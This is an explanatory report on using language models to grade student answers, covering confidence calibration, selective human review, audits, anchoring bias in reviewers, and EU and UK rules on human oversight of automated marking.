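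The models were also overconfident. Leaving voting aside, 86% of their confidence scores were above 0.8. Suppose a model marks an exam answer wrong with 95% confidence, but only 78% of such marks are right. The answer has a 22% chance of being correct, well inside the exam band, but the model's stated 5% would keep a person from checking it. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues advise basing each model's cutoffs on the confidence scores it produces. A teacher can do this by marking a sample of answers by hand and counting how often the model was right at each level of confidence. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may give more accurate confidence scores.

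Besides correcting the confidence scores, a sample of human marks can help identify ambiguous answers. In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had a small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, grade 4,562 short science answers. They also found each single measure of confidence inadequate. They then grouped similar answers and measured how much the human marks varied within each group, since mixed marks suggest ambiguous answers. A statistical model combined this variation with the three measures of confidence and the length of the answer. When people graded the 40% of answers with the lowest combined confidence, the accuracy of the machine's remaining marks rose from 70% to about 90%.

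That is a large gain, but people would have to mark about 46% of all the answers, including the tenth that Cong and colleagues used to build the system. One in ten of the marks that no person checked would still be wrong.

The figures also imply that only about 41% of the machine's marks on the rejected answers were right, since 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 41% gives the overall 70%. On a right-or-wrong question, that is worse than tossing a coin. The human-marked sample evidently contained information about how to grade these answers, so a school might gain as much from using it to improve the grader as from using it to decide which scores to check.

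Another system, *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026), has a built-in correction for overconfidence and did similarly well. It scored between 35% and 65% of short answers at what the researchers consider expert quality and left the rest to people.

A single confidence cutoff probably doesn't work for every question, though it would make selective grading much easier for teachers. *Scoring with Confidence?* (Bexte, Horbach and colleagues, 2024) studied a simpler kind of grader on a real statistics exam and four public sets of answers. The grader compared each new answer with five marked examples of each possible score, copied the score of the closest match and used the similarity between the two answers as its confidence. The researchers then looked for the lowest cutoff that would bring each question up to a target accuracy.

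The cutoffs varied widely between questions, and reaching the target often meant sending more than half of the answers to people. A teacher who used one reasonable cutoff for every question would usually have gained little, because accuracy hardly rose until people were marking a substantial share of the answers. Bexte and colleagues measured accuracy only on the answers that the machine marked alone. This is the right measure, because good human marks on other students' answers don't help a student whose own mark is wrong.

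Language models might behave differently from a similarity score, but the coverage figures of 3.8%, 31.0% and 16.6% above suggest that they also vary by type of question. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) found that agreement with human graders was highest on the simplest of four levels of question. Schools should test a cutoff separately on each type of question, although a single class rarely writes enough answers for a precise test.

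### When several models agree

A school can also have different models grade the same answer and send it to a person unless they all agree. The best figures come from *When AI Grading Should Hold Back*, the software company Netresearch's account of its research team's 2026 conference paper. Eight language models graded 1,056 answers to nine questions from a course on Git, a tool programmers use to track changes to code. When the team accepted only unanimous marks, these covered 61.0% of the answers, and 97.8% of them matched the human mark. A strict set-up that accepted only high-confidence marks, without requiring all eight models to agree, covered 80.0% of the answers, and 94.0% of those marks matched.

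The strict set-up left about 51 mistaken marks among 845 answers, and unanimity left about 14 among 644. With unanimity, people would have to read about 200 more answers to avoid about 37 more errors, or 5.5 answers per error. At the exam costs above, that is worthwhile if the errors are unfairly low marks, which cost 10 each, but not if they are inflated marks, which cost 4. At the practice costs, it isn't worthwhile for either kind of error. Netresearch doesn't report how many errors were of each kind, though it warns that rewording the prompt can shift the balance between them.

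The 14 remaining errors show that the models' mistakes were far from independent. If eight graders were each independently wrong on 10% of answers, all eight would be wrong on the same answer about once in a hundred million answers. Some of the 14 may be mistakes in the human marks, but the models probably also tend to misjudge the same kinds of answers.

Shared mistakes are a much bigger problem with longer work. In *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025), models that graded programming assignments agreed closely with one another but only to a limited extent with teachers. Corsi and colleagues found that combining models didn't reliably improve the accuracy of marking university essays. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026), Zhou, Wang and Li had Grok and GPT grade 180 submissions from a graduate software engineering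 course. The two models often disagreed, and combining their scores in simple ways didn't bring the results closer to the human scores.

These results mainly concern averaging. Even when an average is no better than a single score, a disagreement can still be a good reason for a person to read an answer. If two graders disagree about whether an answer is right, one of them must be wrong. But agreement is weak evidence that a score is right when the graders tend to make the same mistakes. If three models all score a brilliant essay too close to the middle of the scale, they will agree, and a rule that sends only disagreements to a person won't send that essay.

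### Letting students find the errors

The Illinois team instead let students deal with the grader's mistakes themselves on its autumn 2019 midterm exam. Azad and colleagues gave each student one of eight code-explaining questions at random and allowed three tries for full credit. After each try, the software showed whether the answer had earned credit. Once a student had earned credit or run out of tries, it displayed model answers, and students who still had no credit could ask for a person to re-mark their work.

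As the team intended, every student whose correct first answer the grader had rejected eventually got credit by retrying, 73% on the second try and 27% on the third. A few of them gave up on a correct answer and got credit for a wrong one, and Azad and colleagues worry that this will hinder their learning.

But the retries also helped students who guessed, which is why the false positive rate, counted by student, rose from 14.9% to 32.9%. After a rejection, students could reword their explanation or replace it with a different one. Students who had been right reworded 57% of the time, compared with 42% for those who had been wrong. Students who had been wrong were significantly more likely to earn credit with a different answer than with a reworded one. Azad and colleagues describe these attempts as "shots in the dark", and some earned credit for another wrong answer.

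By the end, 203 students had no credit, and seven of them deserved credit. Every student whose correct first answer was rejected had received credit by then, so these seven must have written their first correct answer on a later try. The published rates imply that about 96 students had credit they hadn't earned. The retries and the lenient grader had nearly eliminated unfairly low marks, but there were roughly 14 inflated marks for every unfairly low one.

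Azad and colleagues would probably allow only two tries if they used retries again, and deduct 10% to 30% from credit earned on the second. That would discourage guessing, but it would also penalise a student whose correct first answer was marked wrong and who, by the researchers' own reasoning, deserves full credit. They also suggest a single try with a lower decision threshold, which avoids this problem.

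The appeals found few of the remaining errors:

| Students without credit | Number | Deserved credit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 69 | 4 | 5.8% |
| Didn't appeal | 134 | 3 | 2.2% |

Students could see the model answers when they decided whether to appeal, yet 65 of the 69 appeals were mistaken. The difference between 5.8% and 2.2% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20), but with only seven cases in all, the test could have missed a real ability to spot errors. Appeals might also work better after a single try, when more unfair marks remain.

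Appeals alone would still have been a poor safeguard. Of the seven students with unfairly low marks, four complained. The other three kept quiet and would have lost credit that their answers deserved just as much. Students who are confident or know how to deal with officials are more likely to appeal than those who assume the computer must be right. The roughly 96 students with inflated marks had no reason to ask for a re-mark.

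Azad and colleagues found that appeals helped morale, which is a good reason to keep them. Appeals can also correct errors that selective grading would miss, such as when the grader confidently marks an unusual but correct answer wrong.

### Checking every fail, or every score near the line

The Illinois staff re-marked every rejected answer, so nobody had to appeal to get credit back. This treats quiet and outspoken students alike and removes all unfairly low marks if the checkers are careful. But once students had had three tries, staff read 203 answers to find seven unfair marks, or one in 29. At the exam costs above, a check should find at least one per ten answers read to be worthwhile. Staff could probably have found most of the seven by reading only the rejected answers closest to the threshold.

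Checking only the fails also misses inflated marks, which are sometimes nearly all of the errors. *Work Smart* (Mieskes and Padó, 2018) tested older automated graders on seven sets of short answers. In one set, 87% of the answers were correct, and the grader had learned to approve almost everything. It marked only 16% of the wrong answers as wrong, so a teacher who checked only the answers marked wrong would have read very little and missed the other 84%.

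Mieskes and Padó recommend reviewing whichever mark is rarer, since graders tend to be least reliable there. They estimate that this would save 60% to 80% of the marking on most of their sets. For high-stakes tests, they also recommend checking at least a sample of the more common mark, because the grader's output doesn't show which of those marks are wrong.

In *LLM-based automatic short answer grading in undergraduate medical education*, Grévisse (2024) suggests that when answers are graded on a points scale, teachers spend less time on very high and very low scores and review those in the middle. He based this on 2,288 answers from 12 medical courses, graded by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The rule is reasonable for short answers, where a blank or a perfect match is easy to recognise. But on the ETH Zurich chemistry exam, a fifth of the model's full marks were too high. With essays, a person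 would have to review nearly every one, because the models give most essays middling scores.

When an exam has a pass mark, it makes more sense to look at the student's total. Suppose the machine's totals are right on average, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 marks. A student 2 marks below the pass mark then has a 31% chance of deserving to pass, while a student 8 marks below has a 2% chance. If reading a whole script costs 5, an undeserved fail 50 and an undeserved pass 20, the limits on this chance are again 0.10 and 0.75. Staff should then read every script from 5 marks below the pass mark to 2 marks above it.

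Texas automatically rescores only the tests that fall just below a performance level, which can correct unfair fails but not undeserved passes. Also checking scores just above the level is fairer to everyone who relies on the results.

If the grader is harsh, most of the students it wrongly fails may score far below the pass mark. One of the harsher models in Sunkavalli's study wrongly failed more than half of all essays, and checking only scores near the pass mark would have missed many of them. Staff first need to correct the grader's average error, using a sample marked by hand.

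Grading errors on a small share of answers can distort a system's estimates of what students know. Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024) studied 53,000 maths answers from Rori, a learning platform used in several African countries. A simple rule-based grader had failed on about 1% of the answers. When a language model regraded these, the share of students whose mastery of a skill was misjudged fell from 6.9% to 2.6%.

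### Random audits

None of these rules reliably finds an inflated mark that the grader is confident about. Selective grading skips it because the confidence is high, a check of fails skips it because the answer passed, and the student won't appeal. A check near the pass mark finds it only if the student's total is close to that mark. The only reliable way to find such marks is to have a person read a random sample of the answers the grader was confident about.

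An audit mainly measures errors. If staff read 5% of the confident marks, they correct only about 5% of the errors among them, but they can estimate how common the rest are. If 5 of 100 randomly chosen "right" marks are undeserved, the true rate is probably between 2% and 11%. If none are, it is probably below about 4%.

Staff are more likely to notice rare faults if they check a larger sample. A fault that affects 1% of the confident marks has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100, and a 95% chance in a sample of 300. Finding one case can lead staff to fix many others, as it did in Massachusetts. Staff should sample "right" and "wrong" marks separately, because otherwise the sample may include very few of the rarer kind.

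### Which answers to read first

There are often too few people to check every answer worth checking. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue for ranking answers by how much a review would achieve, rather than by how likely the mark is to be wrong. They calculate the value of a review as r × c × h / q, where r is the chance that the mark is wrong, c is how readily a reviewer could correct it, h is how serious the error is and q is the cost of the review.

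In grading, this formula is the cost rule in another form. For an answer marked wrong, r is the chance p that the mark is unfair, c is the checker's success rate d, h is C_FN and q is R. A review is worth doing when d × p × C_FN / R is above 1, and the lower limit of the review band is where this ratio equals 1. The same substitution for an answer marked right gives the upper limit. Answers inside the band are therefore worth reading, and the formula ranks them if time runs short.

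Park and colleagues tested their ranking on 720 answers, half of them deliberately wrong, to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. A reviewer could check 144 of them. Almost all the answers at the front of the queue were wrong whether they were ranked by risk or by value, but ranking by risk led to about 43 corrections and ranking by value to about 102.

The test used no student work or human reviewers. The researchers decided in advance which errors were correctable, and their ranking favoured those. They also found that the ranking left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because these were harder to correct, and never reached answers that overstated the scope of a claim. The equivalent in a school would be to put off reading unusual or ambiguous answers because they are hard to judge. Those answers may come from the students whom the grader scores most unfairly, so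 a school that ranks by value should set aside some time to review them.

### A plan for one exam and one homework set

Suppose 100 students each answer ten questions marked right or wrong, giving 1,000 answers, and the pass mark is 5 out of 10. The table groups the answers by the grader's calibrated estimate of the probability that they are correct. For each group, it shows the machine's mark and the expected cost of leaving an answer unread. The number of answers in each group is invented, and the costs are those used above. Checking an answer costs 1, so a check is worthwhile wherever the expected cost of leaving the answer unread is above 1 (in bold).

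| Chance of being correct | Answers | Exam | Homework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 300 | Wrong, 0.30 | Wrong, 0.06 |
| 25% | 100 | Wrong, **2.50** | Wrong, 0.50 |
| 40% | 60 | Right, **2.40** | Wrong, 0.80 |
| 60% | 80 | Right, **1.60** | Wrong, **1.20** |
| 77% | 100 | Right, 0.92 | Right, **1.15** |
| 95% | 360 | Right, 0.20 | Right, 0.25 |

For the exam, staff would read these answers before releasing any results:

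1. A random 100 answers, ten from each question, marked without seeing the machine's marks. This tests whether the estimates are accurate. About 46 of them should be answers that the grader was confident were right, and about 4 of those 46 should turn out to be wrong. If 10 are wrong, the estimates are too optimistic and staff should read more of the "right" marks.
2. The other 216 or so answers with an estimate between 10% and 75%, because the expected cost of leaving each one unread is higher than the cost of reading it.
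3. Every remaining answer from students who now have 4 or 5 marks, because a single error could change whether they pass. If there are 20 such students, that is about 137 more answers.

People would read about 450 of the 1,000 answers. Roughly 36 errors would remain among the answers the AI grader scored with high confidence. Most of these would be inflated marks, but few would change whether a student passes. Any student could also ask for a free re-mark after seeing the model answers.

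The second step depends most on careful reading. The 240 answers in the exam band have an expected cost of 522 if nobody reads them, so reading them all is worthwhile only if checkers catch more than 46% of the errors. If they catch half, staff should skip the 80 answers at 60% and read the other 160.

For the homework, the rule selects 180 answers, but the case for reading them is weak. Leaving them unread has an expected cost of 211, and reading them would cost 180, so the gain disappears if checkers miss more than about 15% of the errors. Students would also have to wait for marks they could otherwise get immediately.

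The teacher should therefore release all the homework marks at once and then read a random 50 of the 460 "right" marks, with extra from the hardest questions, where undeserved credit is most common. Four or five of the 50 will probably be wrong. If several students got credit for the same misconception, the teacher can explain it to the whole class and correct the grader, which also helps students whose answers nobody read. The teacher should review a "wrong" mark only when a student disputes it and explains in writing how the answer meets the requirements. Writing that explanation is useful practice even if the mark was fair.

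## Does human review catch the errors, and what do the rules require?

People who have seen a machine's wrong score tend to correct only part of the error, even when the right score is easy to work out. European and British rules mostly require that a competent person be able to overrule the machine in important decisions, but they don't require anyone to show that this person catches its mistakes.

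### How a visible score affects the reader

Two habits make reviewers miss errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, as when a teacher approves a batch of scores without reading them. Anchoring is the tendency to move towards a number already seen, and it can affect even teachers who check the scores. For example, a teacher who would have given an essay 68 might see the machine's 60 and settle on 64.

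The strength of anchoring is how far the reader's score moves toward the machine's, divided by the original gap between the two scores. If a reader would have given 68 alone but gives 64 after seeing the machine's score of 60, the strength is (68 − 64) / (68 − 60) = 0.5. It is 0 if the reader ignores the machine's score and 1 if the reader adopts it. The calculation requires the reader's unaided score, which most studies don't collect.

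In the largest test of this kind in grading, Greek teachers saw a mark of 5 out of 10 for work that deserved 8 or 2. When the mark was presented as an AI's, the teachers' own marks missed the deserved one by an average of 53% of the original error if the AI's mark was too low, and 60% if it was too high. The true effect of anchoring is probably smaller, because some teachers would have missed the deserved mark anyway. Many may dislike giving a student 2 out of 10, whatever mark they have been shown.

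Goulas and colleagues don't state in their main results how many teachers fully corrected the mark. For the low mark, a 5 where the work deserved an 8, the average error of 1.6 points could mean that about half of the teachers left the 5 alone and the rest gave an 8, or that nearly everyone settled between 6 and 7. In the first case schools would need to get teachers to check at all, while in the second they would need to hide the machine's score until teachers had formed their own view.

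Teachers corrected less of the error in inflated marks than in low ones, whether they thought an AI or a colleague had given them. This is weak evidence that teachers miss inflated marks more often, because they may have been reluctant to award a 2. The AI label made teachers correct less only when the mark was too low. That effect was statistically significant among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those confident with technology, but not among their counterparts. The estimates for some of these groups overlap, so it is too early to conclude that teachers who are confident with technology are worse at checking marks.

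The researchers' explanation for the difference is weak. They attribute most of it to teachers seeing the AI as more competent when it was harsh. But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both situations, and they collected these ratings only after the teachers had graded.

Teachers had a list showing which answers were correct, which made the task easier than marking an essay. But they were answering a short online survey that affected no student's grade, so they may have taken less care than usual.

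A second experiment, reported in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), did include people who saw no AI suggestions. It tested tutors and members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, people who had seen its suggestion made significantly more mistakes than people who hadn't. Tutors who saw only the AI's label got 66% of these questions wrong, and members of the public got about 76% wrong.

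The tutors resisted a wrong label about 34% of the time. With the exam costs used earlier, checking a mark can be worthwhile only if the checker catches more than 35% of the errors. Deciding how to tutor isn't the same as grading, so this doesn't prove that checking exam marks is a waste of time. But a school shouldn't assume that its checkers catch well over 35% of errors.

None of these experiments measures what share of wrong marks experienced markers catch on real work, with and without seeing the machine's score, which is the figure a school most needs. The trial registered as *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* could come close. Under its planned design, 1,500 teachers would receive no AI grade, an AI grade, or an AI grade with reasons, and some of the AI grades would be deliberately wrong.

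### Grading first, then looking

The obvious way to prevent anchoring is to have teachers record a score before they see the machine's. *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024) reports a pilot of this in China. Ten trainee teachers and five experienced ones graded 50 English essays by high-school students. They then saw a language model's scores, confidence and reasons, and could revise their own scores.

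Agreement with the reference scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, rose from 0.53 to 0.66 for the trainees and from 0.71 to 0.77 for the experienced teachers, though the second gain could be chance with only five people. The model alone reached 0.73 on the same essays, less than the experienced teachers' final agreement but more than the trainees'. The trainees would have done better to copy its scores.

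So moving towards a machine's score helps when the machine is the better marker, and these trainees arguably moved too little. The pilot didn't test whether they would have followed the model when it was badly wrong. It also had no group that took a second look without the model, so part of the improvement may come from rereading.

If teachers grade each essay before seeing the model's assessment, they save no marking time, because they still do all the marking themselves. The experienced teachers felt that the model made them faster, but this was self-reported in a questionnaire. The extra step gives the school a second opinion on every essay and a record of what the teacher thought before seeing it.

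A course can also use AI only for comments and keep it out of the scoring. In the field experiment in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), teaching assistants received an AI draft of the feedback only after they had finished grading. The draft could still contain mistakes, but it came too late to influence the score. Someone still has to read the draft, and Borchers et al. cite evidence in *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) that teachers often pass on AI comments with little or no change. This doesn't measure carelessness, because a teacher may have read a comment and left it unchanged because they liked it.

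### Showing the evidence as well as the verdict

Reviewers might catch more errors if the AI made a series of small judgements and showed the evidence for each. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a trial of this approach in an economics course at the University of Michigan, with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. For each of about 35 criteria, GPT-4o highlighted the relevant sentences in the essay, judged whether the student had met the criterion and drafted a comment. The assistants could reverse any judgement with a click. Each assistant used the tool for one of two assignments and worked without AI on the other.

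The assistants changed 11.3% of the AI's judgements. In a separate check, an expert assessed 60 of the course's essays and disagreed with GPT-4o on 15.4% of judgements. If that error rate held throughout and every change the assistants made was right, they corrected at most 73% of the errors (11.3 / 15.4) and left at least a quarter uncorrected. This estimate is rough because it relies on one expert and a different set of essays. The conditions favoured catching errors, since the assistants had top grades in the subject and a semester's training, and those interviewed said they made up their own minds before looking at the AI's judgement.

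The number of changes fell from about 4.6 per essay on the first assignment to 0.7 on the second. The researchers credit clearer criteria, which is plausible, but different assistants used the AI each time, so the second group may have checked less. Unless some of the judgements are known to be wrong, a low rate of changes could mean that the AI graded well or that the reviewer was inattentive.

The assistants found that the AI usually erred on the strict side. They preferred this because a reader can look for something the AI marks as missing, but has no prompt to recheck a weak passage it approves. One assistant said of such cases, "I might skip over something." This is opinion, not a measured catch rate, but it fits the earlier studies, in which students rarely questioned a tick.

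The tool saved no time, but it led the assistants to write much longer feedback (286 words per essay compared with 157), and students' revised essays scored about five percentage points higher. GPT-4o also produced those scores, using the same method that had guided the feedback, which may have inflated the gain. On a test that people marked without knowing which students had received AI-assisted feedback, the two groups did about equally well. The assistants' scores also became more consistent with one another, which could reflect better grading or several assistants anchoring on the same AI output.

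Software can save graders time without suggesting a score. In the field test described in *Can AI Assistance Aid in the Grading of Handwritten Answer Sheets?* (2024), software highlighted keywords in students' handwritten exam answers and people decided the marks. This cut grading time per answer sheet by a third. Graders can't anchor on a score they don't see, but highlights can also mislead them, because a correct answer in unusual words may have nothing highlighted and a wrong one may contain every keyword. *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* describes an experiment on reports that flag AI-written text, in which red highlighting of ordinary phrases lowered teachers' scores for language.

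### A second reader where the two disagree

Exam organisations have long used two markers who work separately, with a third reader for large disagreements. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes such a rule for a set of American eighth-grade essays, scored from 1 to 6. The student received the sum of the two scores if they differed by no more than one point, and otherwise an expert decided. The researchers then replaced one of the two human markers with GPT-4.

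The open-weight models that Rangel and Davalos tested were within one point of the human score on 82% to 95% of essays, so a third reader would mark the other 5% to 18%. For 1,000 essays, that means 1,050 to 1,180 human readings, compared with at least 2,000 for two human markers. A school that now uses a single marker would do slightly more work and gain a check on large errors.

Smaller errors and shared errors would get through, as these invented cases show:

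| Deserved score | Human | Machine | Third reader? | Total out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 4 | Yes | The expert decides |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | No | 9 instead of 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | No | 6 instead of 4 |

The second case matters because language models usually score strong work too low. If a machine is one of the markers, many good essays would lose a point and never reach the expert. A school can avoid this by using the machine's score only to detect disagreements and keeping the human score otherwise.

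Two small studies support that narrower role. *Assessing Instructor-AI Cooperation for Grading Essay-Type Questions in an Introductory Sociology Course* (2025) used 70 exams and recommends GPT as a "second grader" that flags inconsistent marks. According to the German science news service idw, a University of Passau team compared GPT with trained assistants on 300 answers from a macroeconomics course and also judged it suitable as a critical second examiner.

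The check works only if neither marker sees the other's score. Suppose a person and a machine are both right on average, each is typically off by 6 marks, and their errors are unrelated. The average of their scores is then typically off by only about 4.2 marks (6 divided by the square root of 2). If the person sees the machine's score and moves towards it, the errors become related, so the average is less accurate than it looks and fewer disagreements are large enough to trigger a third reading.

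Earlier scores can influence AI graders as well. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), researchers showed AI graders a randomly chosen low score as if it were an earlier evaluation of the same answer, and concluded that prior scores compromise the graders' independence. Software that checks teachers' marks should therefore grade the work before it receives those marks.

### The EU's AI Act

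The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. The list in Annex III includes systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". The category can therefore cover practice work as well as exams, if the software's assessment determines what a student does next.

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must allow overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output. Under Article 26, the school or exam board must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

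The Act has an exemption for systems that don't materially influence a decision. Its introductory text gives the example of software that checks, after a teacher has graded, whether the grades depart from that teacher's usual pattern and flags possible anomalies. An AI second grader that sees the work only after a person has marked it might qualify. The exemption doesn't apply to software that profiles individuals, and a school would need legal advice on whether assessing a student's performance counts as profiling. Still, the Act appears to favour having a person mark first, which the evidence on anchoring also supports.

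Under the Act's original text, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as grading. Whether they already bind schools depends on what happened to that proposal, so schools and suppliers should check the date in the Act's current consolidated text.

### Data protection law

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in the Nowak case in 2017 that exam answers count as personal data. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that the person has explicitly consented to, that are necessary for a contract or that the law authorises. Even then, people usually have the right to human intervention and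 to contest the result.

A homework mark would rarely be significant enough. Failing an exam that a student needs in order to graduate probably would be.

A mark can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a teacher signs it off. Guidelines from the European data protection authorities require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision when whoever receives it relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, an AI grader's mark could be an automated decision if teachers nearly always adopt it. The position is different when a teacher reads the work and forms an independent view.

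The UK has loosened its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits significant automated decisions that don't rely on sensitive data, such as health records, as long as the organisation tells people about the decision, lets them respond to it and contest it, and provides human intervention if they ask. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it.

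These safeguards are weak protection against grading errors because they depend on the student asking. On the Illinois exam, some students with unfairly low marks didn't appeal, and students with inflated marks have no reason to appeal.

### Ofqual's position

Ofqual, which regulates school exams and many vocational qualifications in England, is stricter. An exam board can't use AI as the sole means of deciding a student's mark, under a 2024 rule that Ofqual (2026) restated in January. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the regulator, Williamson (2026) gives reasons that include a requirement for human judgement in marking and the risks of bias, inaccuracy and opacity.

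It is not yet settled how much human judgement is enough. The paper's summary rules out AI as the "sole" marker, but a later passage rules it out as "sole or primary" marker. An exam board that had AI mark every script first and people review the results might satisfy the first wording but not the second. Williamson discusses arrangements ranging from a human second marker for every answer to experts who only monitor the statistics, and calls the type and degree of human involvement a key regulatory question. She finds no general case yet that AI marking is valid for high-stakes qualifications, but sees promise in using AI to check human markers.

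The rule also doesn't cover every automated grader. Ofqual's 2024 policy distinguishes AI from computer marking that follows fixed rules set by human experts. Fixed rules are easier to inspect, but students can still lose credit they earned, as apparently happened to the Texas student who typed "ferst".

Some awarding bodies' guidance goes further. NCFE's *Using AI with confidence* requires assessors to review every submission in full, evaluate the AI's output critically and remain accountable for the marks. That rules out skimming, but assessors may still see the AI's mark before reading the work.

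### Could AI marking weaken universities' "academic judgement" defence?

Ofqual doesn't regulate university degrees. In England and Wales, students who have exhausted their university's own complaints process can go to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). Under the Higher Education Act 2004, the OIA can't consider a complaint to the extent that it concerns academic judgement, so it can't decide whether an essay deserved a higher mark.

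Jim Dickinson argued in October 2026 that universities could lose some of this protection by using AI to mark, in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026). His argument has three steps:

1. The protection covers expertise. The OIA defines academic judgement as a matter "where the opinion of an academic expert is essential", and a decision doesn't qualify merely because an academic made it.
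2. The facts of a case and the fairness of the process aren't academic judgement, so the OIA can examine them. Who or what decided a mark is a question of fact.
3. If an academic only signs off a machine's mark, a student can argue that no expert ever formed a view of the work.

Universities usually say that an academic checks every AI mark. Dickinson replies that once the AI's mark is on the page, it becomes the default, and he quotes Ofqual's paper on the risk of anchoring and "uncritical human review". He adds that the university saves little or nothing if academics properly review every answer, but if they don't, it becomes harder to call the mark their judgement.

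The first two steps follow from the OIA's existing rules. The third is a prediction about how the OIA would treat a new kind of case. Dickinson describes a 2025 case in which an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The OIA gave more weight to the marker's account than to a detection tool and sided with the university. A marker who had worked from an AI draft would give a different account.

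The consequences for universities may also be more limited than the title suggests. The OIA still couldn't award the student a higher mark. The natural remedy would be for an academic to re-mark the work, and the new mark would be protected in the usual way. The larger risk is that hundreds of students on a course could ask for re-marking if the OIA found their shared process unfair to one of them.

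In the Greek experiment, the AI label made a difference only when marks were too low. Dickinson is therefore right about the label's effect in concluding that teachers' deference to AI "runs in the direction that hurts students". But teachers left at least as much of the error in marks that were too high as in marks that were too low. Students with inflated marks wouldn't complain, so those errors would never reach the OIA.

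### Would a "human in the loop" catch these errors?

Human review probably catches only some of the errors. The Greek teachers met most of what the rules require. They were qualified, could change the mark, and had the information they needed to see that it was wrong. On average, their marks were still off by more than half of the original error. The Michigan assistants were trained, knew that the AI made mistakes, and spent as long as they would have without it, but they too seem to have missed a good share of its errors.

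The AI Act comes closest to addressing the problem, because it explicitly mentions automation bias. But being aware of a bias doesn't remove it, and Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A teacher who approves marks without reading the essays would not meet the UK legal standard of "meaningful human involvement", but one who reads each essay conscientiously and still ends up halfway between the right mark and the machine's probably would.

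A more useful rule would require markers to record their own mark before seeing the machine's, so that anchoring couldn't affect that first mark. An adjudicator could also see from the record that an expert had formed a view, which would answer Dickinson's objection. The rule would require a full human reading of each piece of work, so it suits exams that people already mark and that need a second check.

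To save marking time, some work has to go without a proper human reading. A school can do this openly, with selective grading in which people mark their share of the answers blind. Or it can have people glance at everything, which looks more like human oversight but may catch fewer errors for the same effort. Current rules may push exam boards towards the second option, because if AI alone marks six of a student's ten answers and a person marks the other four, it isn't clear whether AI was the "sole mechanism" for that student's mark.

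Regulators could avoid this problem by asking exam boards to show how many errors their reviewers catch. Boards in England already monitor human markers by including answers whose correct marks senior examiners have agreed. They could test reviewers in the same way by attaching wrong machine marks to some of these answers, half too low and half too high. If a team of reviewers corrected 30 of 50 wrong marks, its true catch rate would probably be between 46% and 72%. The board would need more than 50 to compare reliably how often reviewers catch each kind of error, and it would have to remove the planted marks before releasing results.
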